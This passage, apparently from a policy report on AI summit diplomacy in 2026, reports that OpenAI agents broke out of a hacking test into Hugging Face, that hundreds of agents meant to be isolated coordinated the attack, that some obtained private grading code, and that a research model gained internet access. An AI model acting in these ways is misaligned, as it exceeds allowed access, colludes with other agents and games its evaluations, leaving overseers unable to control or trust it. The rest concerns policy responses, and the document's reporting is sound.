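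The same month, during a test of their hacking abilities, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with each other, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI said that on 19 July five agents also ran commands on its research computers and obtained private code for grading their work. These events were much closer to the loss of control discussed at Bletchley than anything that had happened before the earlier summits.

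| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | New Delhi summit |
| July | UN Global Dialogue in Geneva; OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies sign a letter on slowing automated AI development |
| 12 August | The Swiss government sets the direction for the Geneva summit |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| September | Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls for a slowdown |
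| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| November | Amodei proposes laws for the leading companies |

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came nine days after the incident on OpenAI's computers and asked the American government to support an international effort on ways to "deliberately pace" AI development. People inside the companies may have been worried for much longer, so the dates alone do not show that the incidents prompted the letter. OpenAI's longer pause had a more direct cause. One of its research models had gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

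Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported Amodei's September call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed giving governments the power to block risky training, and said a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies wanted rules that would protect them from competitors.

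All these proposals arose outside the AI summits, and the letter and Amodei's plan were mainly about government action. They went further than the Seoul commitments by calling for public powers and by not leaving each company to set its own limits. Interest in severe risks had recovered quickly, even though the summit agenda had not shrunk. That fits the view that frightening events and company politics matter more than a meeting's agenda.

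Critics of broad agendas can draw a different lesson. When more than a thousand employees wanted governments to cooperate on the pace of AI, the next summit was still 11 months away, and the last one had left no working group on the subject that they could appeal to. If the Paris and New Delhi summits had continued the work on thresholds, governments might have had a draft agreement ready, though nobody can know whether the Trump administration would have signed it.

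The most promising official talks involved only two governments. Asia Times (2026) reported that on 21 July, two days after the incident at OpenAI, Reuters revealed plans for a dialogue on AI between the United States and China. The talks were to cover the risks of the most advanced models, among other subjects, and in September the two governments agreed to hold them by November. The rivalry that had weakened the larger summits did not prevent this agreement and may have helped to bring it about.

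### The plan for Geneva

The Swiss cabinet set the direction for the June 2027 summit in Geneva two weeks after the employees' letter. One of its two priorities includes the safe use of AI, so "safe" is back in the official language after New Delhi. But "use" normally means what people do with a finished system, and a model can escape its operators' control earlier, during a test, as OpenAI's agents did.

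Outsiders have asked the Swiss hosts for different things. Singh and colleagues want them to discuss a shared scientific institution, modelled on the CERN physics laboratory, that would independently test AI models for countries that cannot afford their own testing. Such a body could combine work on severe risks with access to expensive equipment, which matters to developing countries. Alanoca and Okolo are more concerned with who can attend. Geneva is one of the world's most expensive cities, and they want help with visas and costs for people whom earlier summits left out. CEPA expects the countries that bring offers of computing power, training or finance to set the agenda.

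The Swiss could still use the existing work on severe risks without dropping any of these subjects. The network's testing guidance will be available, and so will its work on agents if members finish it in time. The Seoul ministers' proposals on risk thresholds will be more than two years late by then.
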